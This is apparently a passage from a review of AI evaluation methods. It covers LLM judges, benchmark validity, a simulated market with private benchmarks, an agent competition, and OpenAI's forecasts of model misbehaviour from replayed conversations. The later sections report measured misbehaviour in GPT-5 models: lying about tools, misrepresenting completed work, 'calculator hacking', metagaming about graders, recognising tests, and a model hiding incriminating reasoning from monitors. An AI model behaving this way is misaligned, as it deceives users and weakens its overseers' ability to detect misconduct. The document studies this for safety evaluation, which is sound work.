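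The correction applies only to the judge's grades. If the conversations are simulated, human grades can show that the judge was too generous, but not how a real customer would have replied. The weights should use only traits fixed before the conversation. Testing a new agent would require new conversations.

*CS-WCP* (2026) tests a correction for an LLM judge whose mix of tasks changes after deployment. The method gives a set of labels that should include the right one, instead of a single verdict, and allows for uncertainty about the new mix. In 336 constructed shifts, the sets included the right label 97.3% of the time, compared with 95.4% for a method that ignored the shift, and coverage failures fell from 44 to 13. On 336 natural changes of task, coverage rose from 88.2% to 96.2%. However, the average set contained 1.87 of the two possible labels, so at least 87% of the sets must have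 included both labels, which gives no help in choosing between them.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) imposed a shift by calibrating on easy medical questions and testing on hard ones. Coverage was too high for some groups of answers and too low for others. Weights estimated from the data brought coverage closer to the target.

### When the benchmark never measured the right thing

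Weights and human grades cannot correct an evaluation that measured the wrong quantity. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, study this problem with artificial data, chemical compounds, materials and simple image classifiers. Their argument is general, although none of their experiments involves language models.

In one simulation, each candidate has a benchmark score *b* and a hidden trait *h*. Its deployment value is *b* + 0.9*h*, and it is good enough if this exceeds 0.4. Suppose two candidates both score 0.2 on the benchmark, but *h* is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Their deployment values are 0.65 and −0.25, so the first should be accepted and the second rejected, but the benchmark cannot distinguish them. Averaging more benchmark runs would only make it more certain that both score 0.2.

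The coverage experiment uses the same idea with more dimensions. Each candidate is a list of eight numbers, and each test measures a weighted sum of them. The benchmark's four tests overlap, so they provide only three independent measurements. The deployment quantity is another weighted sum, which depends partly on directions the benchmark does not measure.

Mansouri and Arai then built 95% intervals with conformal prediction, which measures prediction errors on cases with known answers and makes the intervals wide enough to contain 95% of them. Over 50 repetitions, the intervals contained the benchmark quantity 94.98% of the time but the deployment quantity only 10.07% of the time. Their width was right for errors in the benchmark quantity, but errors in the deployment quantity were much larger. For example, an interval of ±0.1 would contain 95% of errors with a standard deviation of 0.05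 but only about 10% of errors with a standard deviation of 0.8.

The largest possible error in predicting the deployment quantity has two parts:

|true value − predicted value| ≤ δ + *R* × *g*

Here δ is the error in predicting the benchmark results, *g* is how strongly the deployment quantity depends on the unmeasured directions, and *R* is how far candidates can differ in those directions. More benchmark data reduces δ but not *R* or *g*. When Mansouri and Arai set δ to zero, they could decide with certainty on every candidate at *g* = 0, but on only 69.9% at *g* = 0.5 and 45.4% at *g* = 1.

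Two changes restored the coverage. Intervals calibrated on direct measurements of the deployment quantity contained it 94.42% of the time, and benchmark intervals widened by *R* × *g* contained it 94.91% of the time. Widening is harder in practice, because an evaluator rarely knows how much an unmeasured trait can vary, whereas the researchers set that amount in the simulation.

Knowing how the hidden trait relates to the benchmark can also help the evaluator decide about more candidates. In the simulation with *b* and *h*, the evaluator could decide about only 16.1% of candidates when *h* might lie anywhere between −1.2 and 1.2, but 97.0% when it knew that *h* was always close to sin(π*b*). If the assumed relationship were wrong, the evaluator would have false confidence in its decisions.

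Results on real data show that the strict definition can exaggerate the practical problem. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, Mansouri and Arai used seven test results to predict an eighth. They grouped compounds with identical results on the seven tests and counted a group as mixed if even one compound's outcome on the eighth test differed from the rest. They report that 97.9% of the groups were mixed, yet predicting the majority outcome in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds.

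Their alternative cut the error to 0.027%, but it decided only 0.66% of cases from the existing results and ran the eighth test on the rest. That saves money only if the test costs less than about 1.2% of what a wrong decision costs. The case for extra measurement is stronger in a materials dataset, because its outcomes were much more evenly split than those in Tox21. The majority rule was wrong 20.3% of the time there, and measuring the missing property was worthwhile if it cost up to a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

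### Separating the causes

The failures in these studies have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Failure | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approves the T-shirt conversation despite seeing every tool call | The judge | A better judge, or code that checks the orders |
| A student gives full marks to a wrong maths answer | The human rater | An answer key |
| PPI++ covers the truth 72.95% of the time and badly weighted answers 2.90% | Wrong weights, or none where they were needed | Random selection of cases with known chances |
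| Human raters are satisfied with failed tasks | Missing information about the database | Access to the tool calls and final orders |
| Coverage near zero when people's answers affect whether they respond | Missing answers from those who stay silent | Follow-up with people who did not respond |
| Benchmark intervals cover the deployment quantity 10.07% of the time | A quantity that nobody measured | Measurements of that quantity |

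The judge's errors on close pairs are hard to assign to a single row, because some come from the judge and some from noise in the measured success rates.

An evaluator can find the cause of an error by working through cases with known answers. If the judge has all the relevant evidence and still gets a case wrong, the error comes from the judge. If the grades are right for each kind of user but the overall average is wrong, the error comes from the weights. If two cases have different right answers but look identical in everything the evaluator recorded, the record is missing information that a better judge or better weights can't supply.

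## Public and private benchmarks in a simulated AI market

In most tests so far, the models stayed the same while the users, tools or judges changed. In a real market the models change too, partly because developers train new versions to do well on benchmarks. If benchmarks reward different abilities from the ones users need, developers may invest in the wrong abilities. Dave and colleagues built a simulated market to study this problem and test a common remedy, which is to keep a benchmark's questions private.

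### Six capabilities and two sets of weights

The simulation describes each developer's model with six numbers between 0 and 1, for reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic ability (using tools for multi-step tasks). Each benchmark has six weights that add up to 1, and a model's score is the weighted sum of its capabilities plus random noise. Each group of users also has six weights, which describe its needs, and its satisfaction with a model is the sum of the model's capabilities multiplied by those weights.

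The table applies this to Orion Labs, one of the six fictional developers, with its capabilities at the start of the simulation.

| Capability | Orion Labs | Weight in the Clinical Reasoning benchmark | Hospitals' needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Coding | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Knowledge | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Communication | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
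| Agentic | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The benchmark overstates what hospitals would get by about 0.04, mainly because they care most about safety, which it hardly tests.

Dave and colleagues define the gap for each benchmark as the published score minus the satisfaction of matched users. They average this satisfaction over 51 user groups, giving more weight to large groups and to groups whose needs resemble the benchmark's weights. A positive gap means that the score overstates these users' satisfaction, and a negative gap means that it understates it.

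The 13 benchmarks give reasoning an average weight of about 0.26, while users' average need for it is 0.18. They give communication an average weight of 0.17, while users' initial need for it is 0.27. A developer that follows the scores will therefore put too much into reasoning and too little into communication.

### One month in the market

The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month:

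1. The developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Research follows a blend of what they believe the benchmarks reward (80%) and what they think users need (20%).
2. Capabilities rise, with diminishing returns, and the evaluator publishes new scores. The published score is the best so far, so it never falls.
3. Developers compare their scores with what they expected and revise their beliefs about each benchmark's weights.
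4. Some developers have safety incidents, and a media outlet reports the news.
5. Users may switch developer, the regulator may intervene, and four types of funder hand out money, which changes the next month's budgets.

Everyone in the market can see the scores and market shares, but only each developer can see its own beliefs and strategy. The simulation also records the true capabilities, the exact benchmark weights and users' true satisfaction, which nobody in the market can see, so the researchers know the gap exactly.

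In one version of the simulation, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes the decisions of the developers, funders and regulator, while the users, media outlet and scoring follow fixed rules. In the other version, everything follows fixed rules, which makes it practical to run 50 times per condition instead of 10.

### What happens when the benchmarks become private

Dave and colleagues compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks are public with one in which all are private. Scores on a private benchmark come out only every three months, and its hidden questions have somewhat different weights from the public ones. The different weights represent differences found in real benchmarks, where developers may have trained on the public questions or similar ones, and the evaluator may have chosen hidden questions that test a different mix of skills.

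An invented example shows how this can raise a score without helping anyone. A model has a capability of 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. A public benchmark gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35, so the model scores 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.605. If the private version weights them equally, the same model scores 0.65. In general, the change is

change in score = sum over capabilities of [capability × (private weight − public weight)]

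Here it is 0.5 × (−0.15) + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.045. Users gain nothing, because neither the model nor their needs have changed. Whether the gap widens or shrinks depends on how satisfied they were to begin with:

| Satisfaction of matched users | Gap with public weights | Gap with private weights | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | +0.025 | +0.070 | Widens |
| 0.62 | −0.015 | +0.030 | Widens |
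| 0.68 | −0.075 | −0.030 | Shrinks |

When language models made the decisions, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. Clinical Reasoning works much like the invented example. Because the benchmarks as a group reward reasoning more than knowledge, developers become stronger at reasoning. The private version then moves credit from knowledge to reasoning, so the score rises while satisfaction does not. The opposite happens on Advanced Math. It gives reasoning a weight of 0.85, so its private version moves credit away from reasoning, which models are good at, and the score falls closer to users' satisfaction.

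In the rule-based version, developers ended up with almost the same capabilities whether the benchmarks were public or private, so a smaller gap does not mean that users got better models. Between 93% and 96% of the change in the gaps came from scoring those capabilities differently. On most benchmarks, keeping the benchmark private made the score a better guide to satisfaction but did little to redirect investment towards what users need.

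### Ruling out other explanations

Scores from private benchmarks also arrive late and with more noise, which alone might affect the gap. Dave and colleagues tested this with a control that used private reporting but left the weights unchanged. Each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of the control runs, about what chance would give. With changed weights, the three gaps that widened did so in all 10 model-driven runs and in 96% to 100% of the rule-based runs.

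The result was consistent even though the market varied widely between runs. Across 50 model-driven runs, Orion Labs' final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, depending partly on when it had its first critical incident. The researchers paired public and private markets using the same random seed, so each pair shared the simulation's internal random draws. But every run also used the same private weights, which the researchers wrote by hand. The repeated runs therefore show that luck within the market did not cause the result, but they do not show whether the weights are realistic.

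The versions with rule-based and language-model developers agreed on the direction of change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. The exception was Adversarial Robustness, where both changes were small. Only the language models could read whether a benchmark was private, and they often mentioned the reporting delay in their reasoning. The agreement therefore makes it unlikely that the result depends on how a language model reacts to the word "private". Both versions use the same scoring, so their agreement doesn't rule out a flaw in it.

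To examine the scoring directly, Dave and colleagues took the capabilities at the end of the rule-based runs and scored them with both sets of weights. This rescoring test reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks and most of its size.

### What the simulation adds to the arithmetic

Even if rescoring explains the result, the simulated market is still needed because the arithmetic requires the capabilities that developers end up with, which depend on months of investment. When Dave and colleagues applied the same formula to the starting capabilities, it gave the wrong direction for Safety Evaluation, Clinical Reasoning and Instruction Following. The simulation shows how following the benchmarks makes capabilities uneven enough to change those three results.

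A simple regression on starting conditions predicted 97% of the variation in how the gap changed, and the full simulation added only 0.2 percentage points. The researchers note that this comparison is unfair to the simulation, because most of the variation comes from fixed differences between the benchmarks' weights. The regression was also fitted to simulated runs, so it could not have replaced them from the start.

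The simulation may be more useful for questions without such a simple formula. In a small trial, the evaluator sold developers extra attempts at each benchmark and early information about new ones. The market became more concentrated in the rule-based version and less concentrated in the two model-driven runs. Neither change is well established, but rescoring a list of capabilities could not have shown how these sales affect concentration.

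### Which assumptions produce the result

The benchmark weights matter most, because every score and every gap depends on them. Dave and colleagues assigned them by judgement and did not measure them from real benchmarks. Which gaps widen also depends on the rest of the market:

- **The other benchmarks.** When the opening set included a test of domain expertise, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. Instruction Following widened with every set they tried.
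- **The users.** When the researchers measured satisfaction only among users with a strong need for safety, four of the 13 results changed direction. The gaps for General Capability and two coding benchmarks widened, and the one for Instruction Following shrank.
- **The developers.** No prompt told them to work out what the private benchmarks rewarded and aim for it. A developer that did so might change which gaps widen.

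The simulation's treatment of memorised questions is also doubtful. Training on the public questions inflates a developer's public score, so the developer should score lower on unseen questions. The simulation represents memorisation as a change of weights, which can raise the score instead. If memorisation is the main difference between a real benchmark's public and private questions, the accidental credit on Clinical Reasoning is less likely to occur.

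An evaluator can use the result without believing that the simulated market is realistic. Before replacing a public benchmark with a private one, the evaluator could ask experts to classify both sets of questions by the skills they require. If the mix of skills is the same, the control with unchanged weights gives no reason to expect the gap to change systematically.

### From one score to a ranking

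Buyers mostly use benchmarks to choose between models, and a change of weights can reverse that choice. Suppose a second model has 0.55 in reasoning and 0.65 in knowledge. It scores 0.615 with the public weights from the invented example, compared with 0.605 for the first model. With equal weights, it scores 0.60 and the first model scores 0.65. The private benchmark therefore ranks the first model higher, even though it is the worse model for users whose needs match the public weights.

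Many real competitions score entries on public tasks first and hidden tasks later, so their results can show how often rankings change. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines one in which AI agents handled industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults in chillers. In the planning track, teams improved how the agent drew up a plan, while the software that carried it out stayed fixed. In the execution track, teams improved that software, while the planning method stayed fixed. All entries used the same model, Llama 3 70B.

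149 teams registered, but only 20 planning entries and 13 execution entries reached the hidden test. The test had 11 scenarios about kinds of equipment that the 11 public scenarios did not cover.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Correlation between public and hidden ranks | 0.69 | −0.13 |

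In the planning track, scores fell by about 11 points, but the team rankings stayed fairly similar. In the execution track, average scores hardly moved, but the rankings changed substantially. The public leader's score dropped from 72.73 to 45.45, and two teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.64 to +0.45 for the correlation between public execution scores and hidden performance, and calls the result only suggestive. Its 13 entries are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public scores carry no information about hidden performance.

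The tests were also very short. These scores correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 11, so each scenario is worth nine points, and the 13 execution entries had only five different public scores. If an entry completes about half of such scenarios, chance gives its score a standard error of around 15 points. If the entries' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, two tests of this length would correlate at only about 0.3 (100/(100 + 225)), even if both used the same kind of equipment. Unfamiliar equipment may well have changed the ranking, but the competition can't separate that effect from chance.

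The fall in planning scores also has more than one possible cause. The organisers ran each team's best public attempt on the hidden test, so some public scores were probably inflated by luck. The hidden scenarios may have been harder too.

The final ranking depended on how the organisers combined the scores. One component ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. When Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and track weights, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

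### Rankings that stayed stable

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found much more stable rankings. Ndzomga tested whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks can predict its result on all of them. The study covers eight benchmarks and agents that differ in both model and scaffold, the software that manages the model's tools, memory and repeated attempts.

Ndzomga imitated a shift by choosing the tasks and fitting the prediction using some agents, then testing it on others. The table gives the results for the best way of choosing tasks on each benchmark. Score prediction is measured by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score.

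| Agents used for testing | Rank correlation | Score prediction (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent left out at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Agents with an unfamiliar scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

With unfamiliar scaffolds, the predictions still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Score predictions were weakest with random groups of agents, where there is no deliberate shift. Some of the decline must therefore have another cause, perhaps having fewer agents to learn from and only a handful to test on.

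The most dependable method was to keep only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. A task that every agent fails cannot separate good agents from bad ones. A task solved with probability *p* provides information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. The 30–70% rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks, but it failed on SciCode, where only four tasks were of medium difficulty. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in capability can make the chosen tasks too easy, and recommends running the full benchmark occasionally.

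### Why both results can be true

As the example of models A and B showed, predicted scores can be badly wrong even when the ranking is right. Suppose an evaluator predicts scores of 40, 60 and 80 for three agents, and they actually score 30, 45 and 60. The predicted order is correct, but *R*² is −0.61, which is worse than predicting the average actual score for all three. If three agents' scores instead go from 50, 55 and 60 to 60, 55 and 50, the average stays the same but the ranking is reversed. The execution track looked more like the second case.

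Rankings were also easier to preserve in Ndzomga's study than in the competition. Ndzomga's agents used many different models, so some were much better than others, while every team in the competition had the same model. The benchmarks in Ndzomga's study had 45 to 307 tasks, while each part of the competition had 11 scenarios.

The biggest difference is that Ndzomga predicted results on a full benchmark from some of its own tasks, whereas the competition's hidden scenarios were entirely new. Ndzomga's selected tasks also count towards the full result, which guarantees some agreement. On Terminal-Bench, 39 of the 89 tasks are used both to make the prediction and to calculate the full result. An evaluator can therefore use Ndzomga's method to estimate results on a familiar benchmark by running fewer tasks, but it does not show that the ranking will hold for new tasks.

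### Predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the evaluation tasks and their ranks on other tasks. The competition's public test had a predictive validity of 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution. Predictive validity depends on the agents and the other tasks as well as the benchmark.

The paper proposes three tests of increasing difficulty. An evaluator would compare the original ranking with rankings on held-out scenarios of the same kind, on a different type of equipment, and on reworded requests with irrelevant details added. Correlations below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests would support the paper's claim that current leaderboards transfer poorly. The researchers have not yet run this experiment.

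They also want leaderboards to rank agents by predictive validity, but this is a correlation calculated across a whole leaderboard, so it can't rank the individual agents on it. Their proposed formula takes an agent's average score and subtracts penalties for an unstable rank and for uneven results across scenarios. They have not settled how large the penalties should be.

All three tests compare one set of benchmark tasks with another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses a broader standard, under which differences between models on a benchmark should correspond to differences in relevant outcomes outside it. It also considers whether the benchmark improves on predictions from general measures of capability. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against deployment results. For industrial maintenance, these results might include how often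 operators override the agent or how many false alarms it raises, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* has no data on either.

Collecting these outcomes for a few agents would not be enough to estimate the correlation precisely. With 20 agents, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.87, and narrowing it to roughly 0.5 to 0.8 would take about 40 agents. Few companies deploy that many agents on the same work, so most will have to judge a benchmark by whether it picked the best of two or three.

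## Forecasting a model's behaviour from past conversations

A company that runs a popular chatbot has the deployment results that leaderboards lack. OpenAI has used such results to check its forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave. Before release, it has the new model answer messages that people sent to the previous one and counts how often it misbehaves, then repeats the count on real traffic after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this method deployment simulation and test it on GPT-5 series models.

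### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the current model's recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the conversation prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any important ones to the list.
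4. Freeze the instructions for an automated grader of each behaviour, and count how often it flags the new replies. That rate is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on its real traffic and compare.

Suppose someone asked the old model for a spreadsheet formula, received a faulty one, and wrote back "that gives an error". The prefix contains these three messages, and the new model writes the fourth.

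The replay replaces only one model reply in the conversation and keeps the user's messages and the earlier replies as recorded. This avoids the main weakness of simulated users, because real people wrote every user message, but no user ever reacts to the new model. If the new model had been there from the start, it might have given a working formula, and the user would not have complained. A new model that annoyed people more than the old one did would also receive more angry messages after release than the forecast accounted for.

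In a replay, the new model also continues from the old model's answers, including any mistakes. In the split-question experiments, a model's own earlier answers seemed to make its later ones worse. The old model may have made more or fewer mistakes than the new one would have.

Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. This suggests that users' reactions mattered little for these behaviours and these closely related models. Reactions could matter more for a model with a very different manner.

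### Twenty behaviours in 1.3 million conversations

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying information first. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The results therefore apply much better to ordinary chat than to office work.

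GPT-5 Thinking graded for 20 behaviours. Eleven involve harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. For these nine, the grader also read the graded model's chain of thought, the reasoning that model writes before answering.

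The same graders assessed the replays before release and the real traffic afterwards, so their mistakes affect both counts. A forecast that matches the observed rate shows that the replays resembled real traffic as the graders judged it. If the graders miss half of all invented tool results, the forecast and the observed rate can agree while both are half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first uses OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", real messages selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine of the 20 behaviours. The second assumes that each behaviour will be as common with the new model as with the old one.

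### Rising or falling

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a behaviour covered by the challenging prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

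Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change and was counted as wrong each time. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. But a test that every model passes can't predict a change. Replays of ordinary traffic avoid this problem as long as the behaviour occurs often enough to count. The simulation's extremism forecasts were all below 2 per 100,000, which probably means only a handful of flagged replies each.

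The comparison is also a little unfair to the challenging prompts, which are designed to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91.

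That correlation is easy to achieve, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that identifies the common ones will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

### The test against the previous rate

Before looking at GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than the previous model's rates. The data did not support it. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66).

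The table shows five of the behaviours, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation worked well for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%, whereas a forecast based on the old rate would have been far too low. It did badly on fabricated facts, where the rate rose slightly but the simulation predicted that it would fall by more than half.

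The test scores each forecast by how improbable it makes the observed count:

loss = −[*k* × log(*p*) + (1 − *k*) × log(1 − *p*)]

Here *k* is the observed share of replies with the behaviour and *p* is the forecast. For the same proportional error, the loss grows with the rate, so a twofold error on a behaviour seen 300 times per 100,000 replies adds about a hundred times as much loss as one on a behaviour seen three times. A few common behaviours therefore determine the result. The simulation did better on lying about tools by about as much as it did worse on fabricated facts. Most of its remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, without which the two methods would have been nearly level.

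Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This split favours the simulation in the first group and the old rate in the second, because the old rate's error is by definition the size of the change. An evaluator also can't make the split before release, since nobody yet knows which rates will change. Of the two methods, though, only the simulation can warn of a change, so the old rate alone is a poor basis for deciding whether a new model is safe.

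The forecasts in the table also date from after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers registered a first set before the release, on 6 March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly beat either simple method. The second set beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the researchers later found a mistake in that calculation, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They advise against treating the corrected result as confirmation. Only forecasts for future models, fixed before release, can settle how well the method works.

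### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation had predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

A forecast like this can go wrong because the conversations changed between the two models, or because the replay differed from the live product. Williams and colleagues separate the two causes by adding a third measurement, in which they replay GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic:

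- **Traffic shift:** compare GPT-5.4's replies to old prefixes with its replies to current ones. The model and the replay system are the same in both, so only the conversations differ.
- **Environment error:** compare GPT-5.4's replayed replies to current prefixes with its real traffic. The model and the mix of conversations are the same, so the difference comes from the replay system.

The two errors multiply:

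observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / replay on current prefixes) × (replay on current prefixes / replay on old prefixes)

For example, if the forecast is 10, the replay on current prefixes gives 20 and the observed rate is 15, traffic shift contributes a factor of 2 and the environment a factor of 0.75. These partly cancel, leaving an overall error of 1.5-fold, so a forecast can be close to the observed rate even when both errors are sizeable.

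For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect replay system, the worst error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Traffic shift therefore accounts for at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator hacking error, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

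It makes sense that a behaviour involving a browser would be affected most, because the model has less opportunity to misuse a browser that is missing or works differently in the replay. The same problem could also hide some of the traffic shift. If GPT-5.4's users asked for more sums than GPT-5.2's users did, a replay that rarely produces calculator hacking would barely show the difference.

The full decomposition requires traffic from the new model, so the company can't do it before deciding whether to release. But it can check the environment in advance by replaying the current model on that model's own conversations. If a replay of GPT-5.2 had produced far fewer than 11 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, that would have been a good reason to distrust the forecast for GPT-5.4.

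More recent data might reduce the traffic error. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers sampled from long periods and now think the most recent weeks might have been a better choice.

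### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Tools pose a harder problem when the model is an agent that can edit files and contact other systems. A single coding task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model making them on live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model (GPT-5.4) play the tools, an emulated environment with some executable parts. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, originally run with GPT-5.4, and replayed the last stage of each with GPT-5.5. The tool simulator had four aids:

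- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it can receive the same result, including a failure such as a lost connection.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy of the project and return the real output.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** This shows what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a live service would probably have returned, without changing anything.

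To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

A result near 50% does not prove that the simulation is accurate, because a judge with no ability would produce the same result. The researchers improved the judge's instructions over eight rounds, alternating with improvements to the simulator. But the judge and the simulator are the same model, so the judge may overlook the simulator's errors. The test also measures how plausible a session looks, while the rate of misbehaviour may depend on a few unusual moments, such as a tool that fails unexpectedly. The StableToolBench experiments suggested that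 an emulator whose responses look real can still change agents' scores.

A better check compares the simulation's rates with known ones. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real sessions, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". This is encouraging, but the sample included only sessions for which the full state of the code was available. It is also the easiest case, because a model replaying its own session will often make the same tool calls and can be given the recorded results. Fewer of those results can be reused for a new model that approaches the task differently.

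OpenAI has since used this kind of simulation on GPT-6 Astra. In more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models this way is safer than forecasting a rate, because errors in the tools that affect both models cancel out. However, OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the graders relied on that reasoning, part of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see.

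### Whether models notice that they are being tested

Another reason to use real conversations is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real use. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each finished transcript as real traffic or a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the conversation was a test of the model's alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

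| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test (%) | Mentions an alignment test (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replays | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00 | 0.00 | 29.06 |
| AIME (maths) | 99.93 | 0.00 | 1.46 |

Scheming here means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend, and reward hacking means earning credit without doing the task as intended. The tests differ greatly from replays. Formats such as exam questions, or a request to produce a file called solution.py, show the model that it is being tested. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests were often with people informally trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

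A model can identify a test when asked without having thought about being tested during the task. GPT-5.2 identified nearly every AIME transcript as a test, but its reasoning on those problems rarely mentioned grading or monitoring. For the alignment tests, the second and third measures are therefore more worrying than the first.

Models showed suspicion less often in replays (0.007%, or about 21 of 300,000 conversations) than in real traffic (0.018%, or about 54 of 300,000), a difference too large to attribute to chance. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests that the difference arises because models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. If so, the replays may have contained too few of these events. That would also matter for the forecasts, since Williams and colleagues note that unexpected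 tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

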